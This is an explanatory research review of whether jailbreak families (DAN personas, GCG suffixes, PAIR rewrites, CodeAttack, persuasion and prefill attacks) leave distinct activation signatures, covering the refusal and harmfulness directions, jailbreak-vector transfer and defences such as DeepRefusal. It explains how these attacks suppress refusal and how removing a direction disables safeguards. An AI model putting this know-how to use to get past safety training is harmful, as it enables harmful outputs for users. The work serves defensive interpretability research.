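# Evidence that jailbreak families leave distinct internal signatures

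## What are jailbreak families, and what counts as an internal signature?

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a forced start to the answer, that makes a safety-trained language model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with weapons, fraud, abuse and similar harms, but since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 users and researchers have found many ways around that training. Some attackers ask the model to play a character. Others append a string of nonsense to the request, or hide the request in computer code. Researchers disagree about whether these attacks also work differently inside the model. Some hold that every successful jailbreak works through one internal change, such as the weakening of a single "refusal" signal. Others think that different kinds of attack leave different traces and defeat the training by different routes.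 The disagreement matters in practice because a defence aimed at one internal change will stop only the attacks that depend on it.

Jailbreaks still work, though unevenly. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and inspect) on 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then in jailbroken form. Jailbreaking raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbroken requests, possibly because they refused anything that resembled a jailbreak or could not understand the altered request.

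Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a grader judges to have produced the harmful answer. Some graders count any answer without an explicit refusal as a success, while others count only answers that would serve the harmful purpose. Maple and colleagues give this difference as one reason they could not always reproduce published rates.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

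A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Developers then train it further on example conversations, some of which contain refusals, and on judgements about which answers are better. This post-training does not seem to teach the model what harm is. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of 18 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. A simple classifier could already tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the base models' internal activity, and post-training did not systematically improve this.

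Post-training strengthened the step from recognition to refusal in all 18 pairs of base and post-trained models. When a request was harmful, certain parts of the network pushed the output harder towards the words that open a refusal, and the median share of that push coming from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%. Weng and colleagues decoded each intermediate state as if it were the model's final output, which suits late layers better than early ones, so the method may account for some of the late concentration. The shift towards late layers is less certain than the stronger push, because they read the base models at the last token of the input and the post-trained models at the point where the answer begins, with extra formatting around the request. When they gave both versions of six models the same input and read them at the same position, the push was still stronger after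 post-training in all six, but its spread over the layers varied between models.

The push also comes at a particular point, the assistant-start position. Software wraps every user message in a chat template, and this position consists of the last few template tokens, between the message and the first token of the answer. When Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) left these tokens out in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the share of harmful requests refused fell from 96% to 58.9% for Llama-3 8B and from 100% to 85.3% for Llama-2 7B. Refusal thus forms to a considerable extent at tokens that have no content of their own. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that, in four model architectures, the activity at the site of the decision spans only 8 to 15 effective dimensions out of thousands.

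A model can therefore fail to refuse because it never registers the harm, or because it registers the harm and answers anyway.

### The families

A jailbreak family is a group of attacks that share a method of construction. Six recur in the literature on model internals.

In role-play and persona prompts, the user asks the model to speak as a character who has no restrictions. The best-known example is DAN ("Do Anything Now"). Optimised suffixes are strings of tokens, usually gibberish to a human reader, that a search algorithm tunes until the model begins to comply. The standard algorithm is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient). Semantic rewriting changes the wording of a request but keeps its aim. In PAIR, the usual example, a second language model rewrites the request and revises its attempt after each reply from the target.

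Code and cipher attacks disguise the request. CodeAttack, for example, presents it as a programming task. Persuasion attacks leave the request readable but surround it with appeals to authority, evidence, emotion or urgency. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, credit earlier work with a list of forty such techniques. A prefill attack leaves the request unchanged. The attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer as though the model had already agreed, and the model continues from there.

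These families overlap. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord and other sites, and found that they averaged 555 tokens and often combined several techniques. PAIR prompts can also mix techniques, because the rewriting model can invent a persona or an appeal to authority. An average over "PAIR prompts" may well be an average over several kinds of attack.

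Nor do researchers agree on how many families there are:

| Taxonomy | Top-level groups | Basis of the sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Maple and colleagues | 4 (with 8 categories and 17 finer types) | How the prompt manipulates the model |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | 7 | The attacker's strategy |

Other schemes group jailbreaks differently. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) sorts 17 methods into six categories, mostly by how the attacker produces the prompt. *BELLS-O* (2026) has three categories and puts optimised suffixes under obfuscation, along with ASCII art and rare languages. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) groups attacks by the training weakness they exploit, such as a conflict between the goals of being helpful and being safe. Prefill is hard to place in any scheme. According to *SoK* (2026), a catalogue of ways to construct malicious prompts,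 the MLCommons scheme lists one prefill attack among methods that alter a prompt's length or add text around it.

Several of these taxonomies sort jailbreaks by "mechanism", meaning the strategy visible in the prompt. Nobody examined a model's internals to create them, so having six named families is not evidence of six internal mechanisms, and two attacks from the same family could work differently inside the model.

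### Layers, positions, probes and patches

The models in question are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector and hands it on. Researchers refer to this running vector, one for each token, as the residual stream, and to its value at a given point as an activation. For the token at position *i*, layer *l* does the following:

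$$x_i^{(l+1)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{attention update} + \text{MLP update}$$

The attention update brings in information from other tokens through several parallel units called attention heads. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) update transforms the information already at the token's own position. Every measurement of an activation is therefore specific to a layer and a token position, and results from studies that use different layers or positions may differ without contradicting each other.

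In these models, each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The last token of the request can therefore draw on the whole request, and the assistant-start tokens can draw on everything before them. These template tokens are a convenient place to compare attacks because they are the same for every prompt, so any difference in activation there must come from the preceding text. The last token of the request varies between attacks. It is usually a fragment of gibberish in a GCG attack and may be an ordinary word in a role-play prompt, so part of any difference at that position reflects the token itself.

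A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to predict a label, such as "harmful" or "this jailbreak will succeed". If it does well on prompts it hasn't seen, the activations contain information about the label. The stricter held-out-family test leaves one attack family out of the training data and checks whether the probe works on that family.

Activation patching is an intervention in which the researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies activations from one run into the other and checks whether the behaviour changes. Weng and colleagues used it to connect recognition with refusal. Patching attention updates in earlier layers changed how strongly the model finally leaned towards refusal. Restoring the original MLP updates in later layers then removed much of this change, while restoring later attention updates removed far less. The early patch evidently acted largely through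 the later MLPs.

### The refusal direction and the harmfulness direction

The measurement at the centre of the dispute is simple to compute. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations of each group and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

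*D* is a set of instructions, and *t* is one instruction in it. The formula gives one candidate vector for each combination of layer and assistant-start token. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on a separate set of prompts and chose as the refusal direction the one that best reduced refusal when removed and induced it when added. The projection of an activation *x* onto this direction measures how much of the direction *x* contains. It is the dot product *x · r̂*, where *r̂* is the refusal direction scaled to length 1.

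The harmfulness direction comes from the same subtraction, but at the last token of the request, before the template tokens begin. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, so only the token position differed. Zhao and colleagues also changed the comparison, contrasting refused requests with accepted ones for their refusal direction, so "the refusal direction" is not quite the same vector in every paper.

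Zhao and colleagues tested whether the names "harmfulness direction" and "refusal direction" fit by asking models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly" for harmless requests, as expected if the model now treated them as harmful. Pushing along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". On Llama-2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular.

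An invented example with two-dimensional activations shows how a projection can lose information. Suppose activations average (3, 2) for harmful requests and (0, −2) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8). A plain harmful request gives the activation (2, 1), and two attacks on the same request change that activation.

| Invented input | Activation | Projection | Distance from the plain request |
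|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | (2, 1) | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 | 0 |
| Attack A | (1, −1) | 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 | about 2.2 |
| Attack B | (−2, 4) | −0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 2.0 | 5 |

Attack A moves the activation a little over two units and eliminates the refusal signal. Attack B moves it more than twice as far but leaves that signal unchanged, because the movement is entirely perpendicular to the refusal direction. If attack B succeeds, a drop in the signal at this layer and position cannot be the reason, although the signal might still drop later.

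Prefill attacks are close to a real case of this. The forced opening comes after the assistant-start position, and later tokens can't affect earlier positions through attention, so the projection at the assistant-start position must be the same as for the plain request.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, which leaves far more room for movement in directions other than the refusal direction. Llama-3.1 8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a step in a random direction would have, on average, 1/4,096 of its squared length along any one chosen direction. Activations do not move at random, but any heavy rewording of a prompt, harmful or not, should produce a large shift in roughly these other directions. Such a shift is therefore weak evidence of a second way to defeat refusal.

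### Signature, predictor and cause

An internal signature is a measurable pattern in a model's activations that accompanies one attack family and not others. Showing that activations differ between families is enough to find one. Chua and colleagues did this when they plotted successful DAN, PAIR and CodeAttack prompts by harmfulness and refusal and found that the three families fell in separate regions. But code and role-play are different kinds of text, so some separation would appear even if the attacks all worked the same way. Failed prompts from the same family would be a useful control. If they also show the pattern, it reflects the prompt's style and is unrelated to whether the attack succeeds.

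Predicting which attempts succeed is a harder test. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) reports that probes trained on 10,800 attempts with 35 attack methods predicted success well for the kinds of attack they were trained on. But an accurate probe may still be tracking a by-product of success rather than a cause. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues urge caution about what to conclude from the mere presence of information in a network, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), another survey, treats causal tests as the usual next step after probing.

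A probe can find information in a model's representations that the model does not use in its output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the representation that covered the objects, but patching those parts no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer, although probes found little there. *SafeDepth* (2026) reports a case closer to jailbreaks. A probe at layer 16 strongly identified a request as harmful whether or not the model went on to refuse, and changing one later layer was enough to reverse the outcome.

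A mechanism here is the chain of internal changes that makes an attack succeed. A claim about mechanisms is therefore a causal claim, and to establish one a researcher has to alter the suspected link and see the outcome change. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that even this kind of test may not identify a unique circuit, meaning a subnetwork that researchers isolate to explain a behaviour. If changing one circuit flips the behaviour, changing a different one may flip it too. Similarly, a direction that controls refusal need not be the one that every attack acts on.

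## What is the evidence that jailbreaks share one mechanism?

The unified view is that all jailbreaks work through one internal change. Its strongest version holds that a safety-trained model can recognise many kinds of harm but turns recognition into refusal through a single direction in its activations, the refusal direction. On this view, a jailbreak can succeed only if activation along that direction is too weak to trigger a refusal, so a defence that keeps it strong will stop every family of jailbreaks.

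### One direction controls refusal

The best evidence that refusal depends on a single direction comes from Arditi and colleagues, who tested 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which the models normally refused. Removing the refusal direction from the models' activations reduced refusals and made unsafe answers common. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

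Removing the refusal direction did not always stop models from refusing. Llama-2 models come with a default system prompt that tells them to avoid harmful content. On the HarmBench set of harmful requests, Llama-2 7B without its refusal direction gave harmful answers to 22.6% of requests when this prompt was present and 79.9% when it was absent. For the 70B model, the figures were 4.4% and 62.9%. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the altered models were still following the system prompt. If so, a model can refuse through ordinary instruction-following, and a jailbreak may have to overcome that as well.

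In a smaller study, Arditi and colleagues tested one adversarial suffix on one model, Qwen 1.8B, to see how it affects the activations' similarity to the refusal direction. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token of the prompt, similarity was high for the plain requests and those with random suffixes, but the adversarial suffix lowered it to roughly the level of harmless requests.

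The eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction normally attend to the harmful request. When the adversarial suffix was added, they attended mostly to the suffix and contributed much less to the refusal signal.

The signal fell before the answer began, so the drop could be a cause of the jailbreak's success. But this finding is observational and covers a single suffix. Elsewhere in the study, Arditi and colleagues use GCG, PAIR and human-written jailbreaks only to compare success rates. They did not examine how role-play, semantic rewriting, code, persuasion or prefill attacks affect the refusal direction.

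In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) computed the refusal direction in the same way and also found that similarity to it fell markedly under adversarial prompts. They concluded that jailbreaks in general inhibit the direction. Because they treated adversarial prompts as one group, their result supports the unified view but doesn't show that the fall occurs in every jailbreak family.

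### Jailbreak vectors transfer between attacks

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether jailbreaks share one mechanism. It uses 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests to examine whether the internal change that one type produces can be used to undo the others. Four of the seven models were easy to jailbreak (Vicuna 13B and 7B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B), and three were more resistant (Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B).

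The attacks included amoral personas, restrictive style rules, requests buried among unrelated tasks, requests framed as Wikipedia articles, requests split into pieces, and GCG suffixes. They did not include persuasion attacks, PAIR rewrites or true prefills, all of which appear in the literature. Ball and colleagues also left out two common ciphers, and simple disguises such as leetspeak succeeded too rarely to be useful.

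For each effective type of attack they extracted a jailbreak vector. They took 282 harmful requests, ran each one with and without the jailbreak, and averaged the difference in activations at the end of the prompt:

$$v_j^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{t \in D}\left[x^{(l)}(t \text{ with jailbreak } j) - x^{(l)}(t)\right]$$

Here *D* is the set of requests, *j* the type of jailbreak and *l* a layer near the middle of the model. The vector describes how that jailbreak typically changes the activations. They then took up to 20 successful attacks of each type, none of which had been used to build the vectors. They subtracted a jailbreak vector at every token while the model processed the prompt and wrote its answer. If GCG and a persona attack work in the same way, subtracting the persona vector should stop GCG too.

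It usually did. Every attack in the test had succeeded beforehand, so the starting success rate was 100%.

| Model | Attack types | Average success after subtracting a jailbreak vector | Highest average for any one vector | Average success after subtracting a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 13 | 2.3% | 13.1% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 13 | 2.4% | 13.9% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 12 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 61.3% |
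| MPT 7B | 14 | 4.5% | 10.7% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 2.5% | 5.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | 14.1% | 17.8% | 57.2% |

These averages include each vector's effect on its own type of attack, but excluding those results raises the worst average among the four easily jailbroken models only from 13.9% to 15%. The GCG vector transferred as well as any other, even though GCG's gibberish suffixes differ from one request to the next. Subtracting this vector stopped every attack of every type on both Vicuna models and Qwen.

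Across the four easily jailbroken models, 12 of the 626 combinations of a vector with a different type of attack were exceptions, with at least 30% of the attacks still working. Nine of the 12 involved vectors from Wikipedia framings or from requests buried among distractor tasks. The worst case was on MPT 7B, where a Wikipedia vector left 55% of the style-rule attacks working. On Llama 3.2 3B, the distractor vector left an average of 17.8% of attacks working, but the reported standard deviation implies that about half of the attacks of one type survived and none of the other two. Each combination had at most 20 attacks, so individual percentages are rough, but chance alone is unlikely to explain why the failures cluster around a few vectors.

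The Llama results are weaker evidence because few attacks worked on those models. One of the successful attacks combines a hypothetical scenario, instructions not to refuse and an optimised suffix, so its vector would be expected to have something in common with that of a plain instruction not to refuse.

Random vectors of the same length also stopped a fair number of attacks, sometimes by ruining the output. On Vicuna 13B, the success rate of one type of attack fell to 0% because the model produced only a line break. Subtracting jailbreak vectors usually produced a clear refusal instead, but it also lowered scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Scores fell by up to 2.8 percentage points on the Vicuna and MPT models, up to 5 on the Llama models and 16 on Qwen, which had the most complete transfer of the four easily jailbroken models.

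Two further checks support a causal reading. First, the effect on Qwen depended on which layer the vector came from. Vectors from layer 4 left 63% to 74% of attacks working, hardly better than random vectors, while those from layers 15 and 25 left 0.4% to 28%. Vectors from layer 40 left 25% to 43%, but often stopped attacks by garbling the answer. Second, when Ball and colleagues added jailbreak vectors to plain harmful requests on the four easily jailbroken models, 27% to 93% of the requests succeeded, compared with at most 19% for random vectors, so the vectors evidently capture something that can make a jailbreak work.

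A jailbreak vector derived from one attack may not capture what makes other attacks work, even if subtracting it stops them. Arditi and colleagues showed that pushing a model strongly enough towards refusal makes it reject even harmless requests. If subtracting a jailbreak vector pushes the model towards refusal in this way, it could stop an attack that had succeeded through a different mechanism. The transfer results are therefore good evidence that different attacks can be undone at a common point before or during the answer, but weaker evidence that the attacks share a cause.

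### Similar vectors and lower perceived harmfulness

The jailbreak vectors also resembled one another, with an average cosine similarity between 0.49 and 0.66 on the four easily jailbroken models. Ball and colleagues compared them with two control vectors, one for translating harmful questions into Italian, which rarely worked as a jailbreak, and one for the difference between happy and sad statements. Both controls were less similar to the jailbreak vectors than those vectors were to one another, although the gap was smaller on MPT 7B.

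Nearly every jailbreak wraps the request in extra text, and the vectors compare the wrapped request with the bare one. Some of the similarity may therefore come from the wrapping. The controls don't rule this out because neither involves wrapping.

The same activations can contain both a component that jailbreaks share and a signature of the jailbreak's family. In the earlier version of *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) plotted the shifts for individual prompts and found that they clustered by type of jailbreak, even for GCG. On the Vicuna models, related types, such as attacks that impose style rules, lay near each other.

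Ball and colleagues proposed that the shared component makes the model represent a request as less harmful. They built a harmfulness vector by comparing harmful questions with harmless rewrites of them, and measured how closely each prompt's activations matched it. Successful jailbreaks lowered the match at the end of the prompt in most models, and lowered it most in Vicuna 13B.

MPT 7B showed much smaller falls. Its harmfulness vector may have been poor. In the published example, adding the vector to a harmless question led MPT 7B to give a disclaimer and then a helpful answer, whereas the Vicuna and Qwen models refused outright.

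The size of the drop in perceived harmfulness was a poor guide to whether an attack worked. Requests hidden among poetry tasks produced some of the largest drops but worked only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. An "evil confidant" persona produced a comparatively small drop on Qwen and worked 96% of the time. The attacks could still share a mechanism, because perceived harmfulness may only have to fall below some threshold.

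To get a better idea of how much harmfulness matters, Ball and colleagues ran a causal test in which they removed the harmfulness component from each jailbreak vector and repeated the subtraction. If the original vectors stopped other attacks by restoring perceived harmfulness, the edited vectors should be less effective.

Average success rose substantially after the subtraction on most models: from 2.3% to 48.0% on Vicuna 13B, from 2.4% to 39.7% on Vicuna 7B, from 0.1% to 29.6% on Qwen, from zero to 58.3% on Llama 2 13B and from 14.1% to 35.4% on Llama 3.2 3B. On MPT 7B it barely changed, from 4.5% to 6.6%. The paper's summary also gives 35.4% for Llama 3 8B, but its detailed results for that model are 0% for one vector and 37.5% for the other, which average about 19%.

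Removing the harmfulness component affected some vectors much more than others. On Qwen, a style-rule vector without that component still cut attack success to 3.3%, while a Wikipedia vector without it left 85% of attacks working, more than a random vector did. Harmfulness seems to account for almost all of the transfer from some attacks and very little from others. It accounts for only a small part of the vectors' geometric similarity, since they remained nearly as similar after its removal. Ball and colleagues conclude that lower perceived harmfulness is central to jailbreak success in almost all the models but not the only component.

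The "harmfulness" that Ball and colleagues measured may include a good deal of refusal. They read the vector at the end-of-instruction tag, which is the kind of template token where Arditi and colleagues found refusal. Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness at the last token of the request instead. Ball and colleagues tried to address this by averaging over the whole prompt, and again found that jailbreaks lowered the measure, though mostly by less. Whether the vector represents harmfulness or refusal, the evidence points to a shared change before the answer starts, so it is relevant to why jailbreaks succeed. It does not settle whether they prevent the model from detecting harm or from refusing once it has detected it.

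### A defence built on the unified view

If all attacks work by suppressing the refusal direction, a model that has learned to refuse without that direction should resist all of them. Xie and colleagues based a defence called DeepRefusal on this idea. They fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests while removing the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and token positions. They also trained the models to stop and refuse partway through a harmful answer.

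The results for Llama-3 8B show what each part of the training contributed. The figures are attack success rates.

| Training | CodeAttack | GCG | Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 87.1% | 24.0% | 86.8% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 58.8% | 62.0% | 82.7% |
| With harmful openings only | 46.7% | 50.0% | 3.0% |
| With the refusal direction removed only | 5.2% | 50.0% | 83.7% |
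| With both | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% |

The full method did very well against CodeAttack and GCG, neither of which was used in training, as one would expect if jailbreaks share one mechanism. The results for each part of the method alone are harder to reconcile with that view. Training without the refusal direction nearly eliminated successful CodeAttack jailbreaks but did not reduce prefill attacks, which required training on harmful openings. Only the combination worked against GCG, even though Arditi and colleagues had seen the refusal direction suppressed in GCG attacks.

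A similar exception occurred on Mistral 7B, where the full defence reduced CodeAttack's success rate only from 86.5% to 73.5%. On Llama-3 8B, Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B, it reduced the rate to 0.2% or less. These results suggest that suppressing the refusal direction matters more for some attacks than for others. They cannot identify a cause by themselves, because fine-tuning changes a model in many ways at once and the GCG tests used only 100 requests.

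### Shared machinery for the harmful answer

After a model fails to refuse, it still has to write the harmful answer. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the parameters that let Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models do this. They collected harmful answers from versions of the models that could no longer refuse, and estimated how much each parameter contributed to those answers. They then zeroed the most important parameters, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

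Setting selected parameters to zero greatly reduced harmful answers under eight different jailbreaks, including prefill. These parameters made up only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Performance on general tests remained largely intact, but the models became more cautious and followed instructions somewhat less well.

The parameters were also shared across kinds of harm. Orgad and colleagues identified parameters using one category, such as malware, altered them, and tested the model on other categories, such as hate speech and physical harm, after excluding requests that belonged to both. The model gave fewer harmful answers for almost every pair of categories. The parameters for different harms overlapped substantially, but those for malware hardly overlapped with those for trivia questions.

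This machinery is separate from refusal. With refusal also disabled, the altered models often produced incoherent text instead of usable harmful answers, so increased refusal cannot fully explain the effect. The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were harmful. Fine-tuning on harmful examples restored much of the lost ability, which suggests that the knowledge was still there.

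Orgad and colleagues claim that these parameters are necessary for producing harmful answers, but not that they are sufficient. Their finding is strong evidence that jailbreaks share a later step, but little evidence that they succeed for the same reason, because attacks that defeat refusal in unrelated ways could all depend on the same parameters to write the answer.

### What a single mechanism predicts

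If jailbreaks share one mechanism, successful attacks from every family should lower the projection of the model's activations onto the refusal direction, compared with the same harmful request asked plainly. The size of the drop can vary as long as it is large enough to prevent refusal. Failed attacks of the same kind should produce smaller drops. A family that reliably succeeds while the projection stays high would be a counterexample, unless the projection drops at a later layer or token than the one measured.

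If jailbreaks share one mechanism, they should also act at the same site. For example, if a persona prompt and a GCG suffix both interrupt the step from recognising harm to refusing, patching in activations from the plain request should restore refusal at the same layers and token positions for both, and the same attention heads should be involved. If one attack instead prevents the model from registering harm in an early layer and another blocks refusal in a late one, both could lower the final projection without sharing a mechanism in this stronger sense.

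Finally, if jailbreaks share one mechanism, a probe that learns to predict jailbreak success from the shared internal change should also predict it for jailbreak families left out of its training. Failure would be evidence against a single mechanism, but not decisive evidence, because the probe may have relied on the style of its training prompts and missed a shared change.

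## Do all successful jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal?

In most attack families that researchers have measured, successful attacks lower the projection onto the refusal direction. The main reported exception is PAIR, which rewrites a request until the target model answers it. In one experiment on Llama-3.1 8B, PAIR prompts succeeded while the refusal signal stayed high. That experiment measured harmfulness and refusal separately, using a distinction Zhao and colleagues had drawn a year earlier.

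### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so comparing the two groups can't show whether an activation reflects harm or refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore studied harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused, such as a question about how to "strangle" options, which is a trading strategy.

They used Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B. At each layer they averaged the activations of the harmful requests that the model refused and those of the harmless requests that it answered. They then scored each mistake by which average it resembled more:

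$$s^{(l)} = \cos\left(x^{(l)}, \mu^{(l)}_{\text{refused harmful}}\right) - \cos\left(x^{(l)}, \mu^{(l)}_{\text{answered harmless}}\right)$$

Here *x* is the activation for one request, *μ* is a group average and *l* is the layer. A positive score means the request looks more like a refused harmful one.

At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model answered mostly grouped with other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused mostly grouped with other harmless ones. At the assistant-start position, both kinds of mistake grouped by whether the model answered or refused. This happened in all three models, although in Llama-2 the grouping by behaviour appeared only in later layers.

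Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to harmless requests can make a model refuse them. Llama-3 refused up to 94% of harmless requests with the harmfulness direction added and up to 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on Llama-2 and Qwen2, where representing a request as harmful apparently did not always lead to refusal.

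The causal test, which asked models whether a request could cause harm, also worked in reverse. Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests made the models answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

But the two interventions also differed in which tokens they changed. Zhao and colleagues applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question about harm. They applied the refusal direction to every input token, including the template, because it had almost no effect otherwise. At the template tokens, the refusal direction may directly affect the choice of words, since "No" is a typical way to begin a refusal, and this could hide a change in the model's judgement. The test is therefore good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects judgements of harm, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not.

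### Jailbreaks that leave harmfulness intact

Zhao and colleagues then measured three kinds of attack: GCG suffixes, persuasive rewrites, and templates that wrap the request in carefully designed text. GCG and template prompts generally had negative refusal scores, as requests the model accepts do, but many still had high harmfulness scores. Persuasive rewrites sometimes had negative harmfulness scores, as harmless requests do.

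The table shows the share of successful jailbreaks that a detector based on the harmfulness score still classified as harmful.

| Model | GCG suffixes | Templates | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100% | 100% | 41.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | 91.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 53.5% | 75.0% |

On the two Llama models, suffixes and templates rarely hid the harm, while persuasion hid it in 35% to 58% of successful attempts. On Qwen2, templates hid it more often than persuasion. The effect of persuasion also varied within each model. Even on Llama-2, about four in ten successful persuasion prompts still counted as harmful, so a family average would combine prompts with quite different effects.

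These results seem to conflict with those of Ball and colleagues, who reported that perceived harmfulness dropped for many types of jailbreak, including GCG. But the drop they measured may partly have been a drop in the refusal signal.

A low refusal signal is weak evidence of how an attack works. Zhao and colleagues point out that jailbreaks may resemble harmless requests at the assistant-start position because the model accepts both. If activations there reflect a decision the model has already made, every successful attack should show a low refusal signal, whatever caused the decision. An attack that succeeds despite a high refusal signal would be far more informative, because it would mean that the model decides later or that something overrides the signal.

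### Three attacks on two axes

Chua and colleagues looked for such differences by projecting successful DAN, PAIR and CodeAttack prompts onto both directions. They left out GCG because Arditi and colleagues had already found that an adversarial suffix suppresses the refusal direction. They derived the two directions using harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set of plainly worded examples, and harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations.

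In Llama-3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the harmfulness and refusal directions are most alike around layer 12 and differ most in layers 20 to 28. Chua and colleagues plotted the prompts at layer 27, where the two directions are nearly perpendicular.

| Input | Family | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | None | High | High |
| DAN | Persona | High | Low |
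| PAIR | Semantic rewriting | Negative | High |
| CodeAttack | Code | Low, close to harmless requests | Low, close to harmless requests |
| Harmless request | None | Low | Low |

DAN prompts produce a harmfulness signal but no refusal signal, as Zhao and colleagues found for templates on the Llama models. CodeAttack prompts produce neither signal. Surprisingly, PAIR prompts produce a refusal signal but no harmfulness signal, and the model still answers them.

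The harmfulness readings were similar at other layers. DAN prompts, like plain harmful requests, activated the harmfulness direction from layer 12 to layer 28, while readings for CodeAttack stayed near zero throughout. PAIR's readings were negative in nearly every layer, most strongly in layers 0 to 4 and 28 to 32. The model has done little processing by layer 4, and a projection can reflect the token at which it is read, so part of PAIR's negative reading probably comes from wording alone.

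### The signals return during the answer

Chua and colleagues also looked for harmfulness and refusal in the answers. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of harmless answers, refusals and harmful answers. They got the harmful answers by removing the refusal direction from the model. The harmfulness direction for the answer was the average for harmful answers minus the average for harmless ones, and the refusal direction for the answer was the average for refusals minus the average for harmful answers.

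On Llama, both signals were strong in DAN and PAIR answers, which clustered with the continuations of plain harmful requests. CodeAttack answers had weaker signals but were still distinct from harmless answers. The results on Qwen-2.5 7B were similar. Chua and colleagues conclude that a model can detect harmful content while writing it, even when it did not detect harm in the request, but that the refusal signal then comes too late to change what the model writes.

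The return of the harmfulness signal is not surprising, because a direction that separates harmful answers from harmless ones should respond to almost any harmful answer, whether or not the model uses that information.

The return of the refusal signal is harder to explain, because its direction separates refusals from harmful answers and a successful jailbreak should therefore score low on it. Some of the answers may have contained disclaimers or partial refusals. Plotting each attack at the token where its signal peaked could also have raised the values. In the layer profiles for Llama, however, CodeAttack's refusal signal during the answer was negative in layers 24 to 32.

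### Is PAIR a real exception?

Chua and colleagues describe their results inconsistently. They list as a main contribution the finding that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model processes the prompt. Elsewhere they write that attacks suppress harmfulness, refusal or both, and only this second claim fits their PAIR result on Llama.

Their results for Qwen-2.5 7B do not clearly reproduce the three-way split. CodeAttack again overlaps with harmless requests, but DAN and PAIR both have moderate to high values for harmfulness and refusal, with DAN closer to plain harmful requests. Taken at face value, this would mean that two attacks succeed without removing the refusal signal, and that PAIR does not hide the harm on this model.

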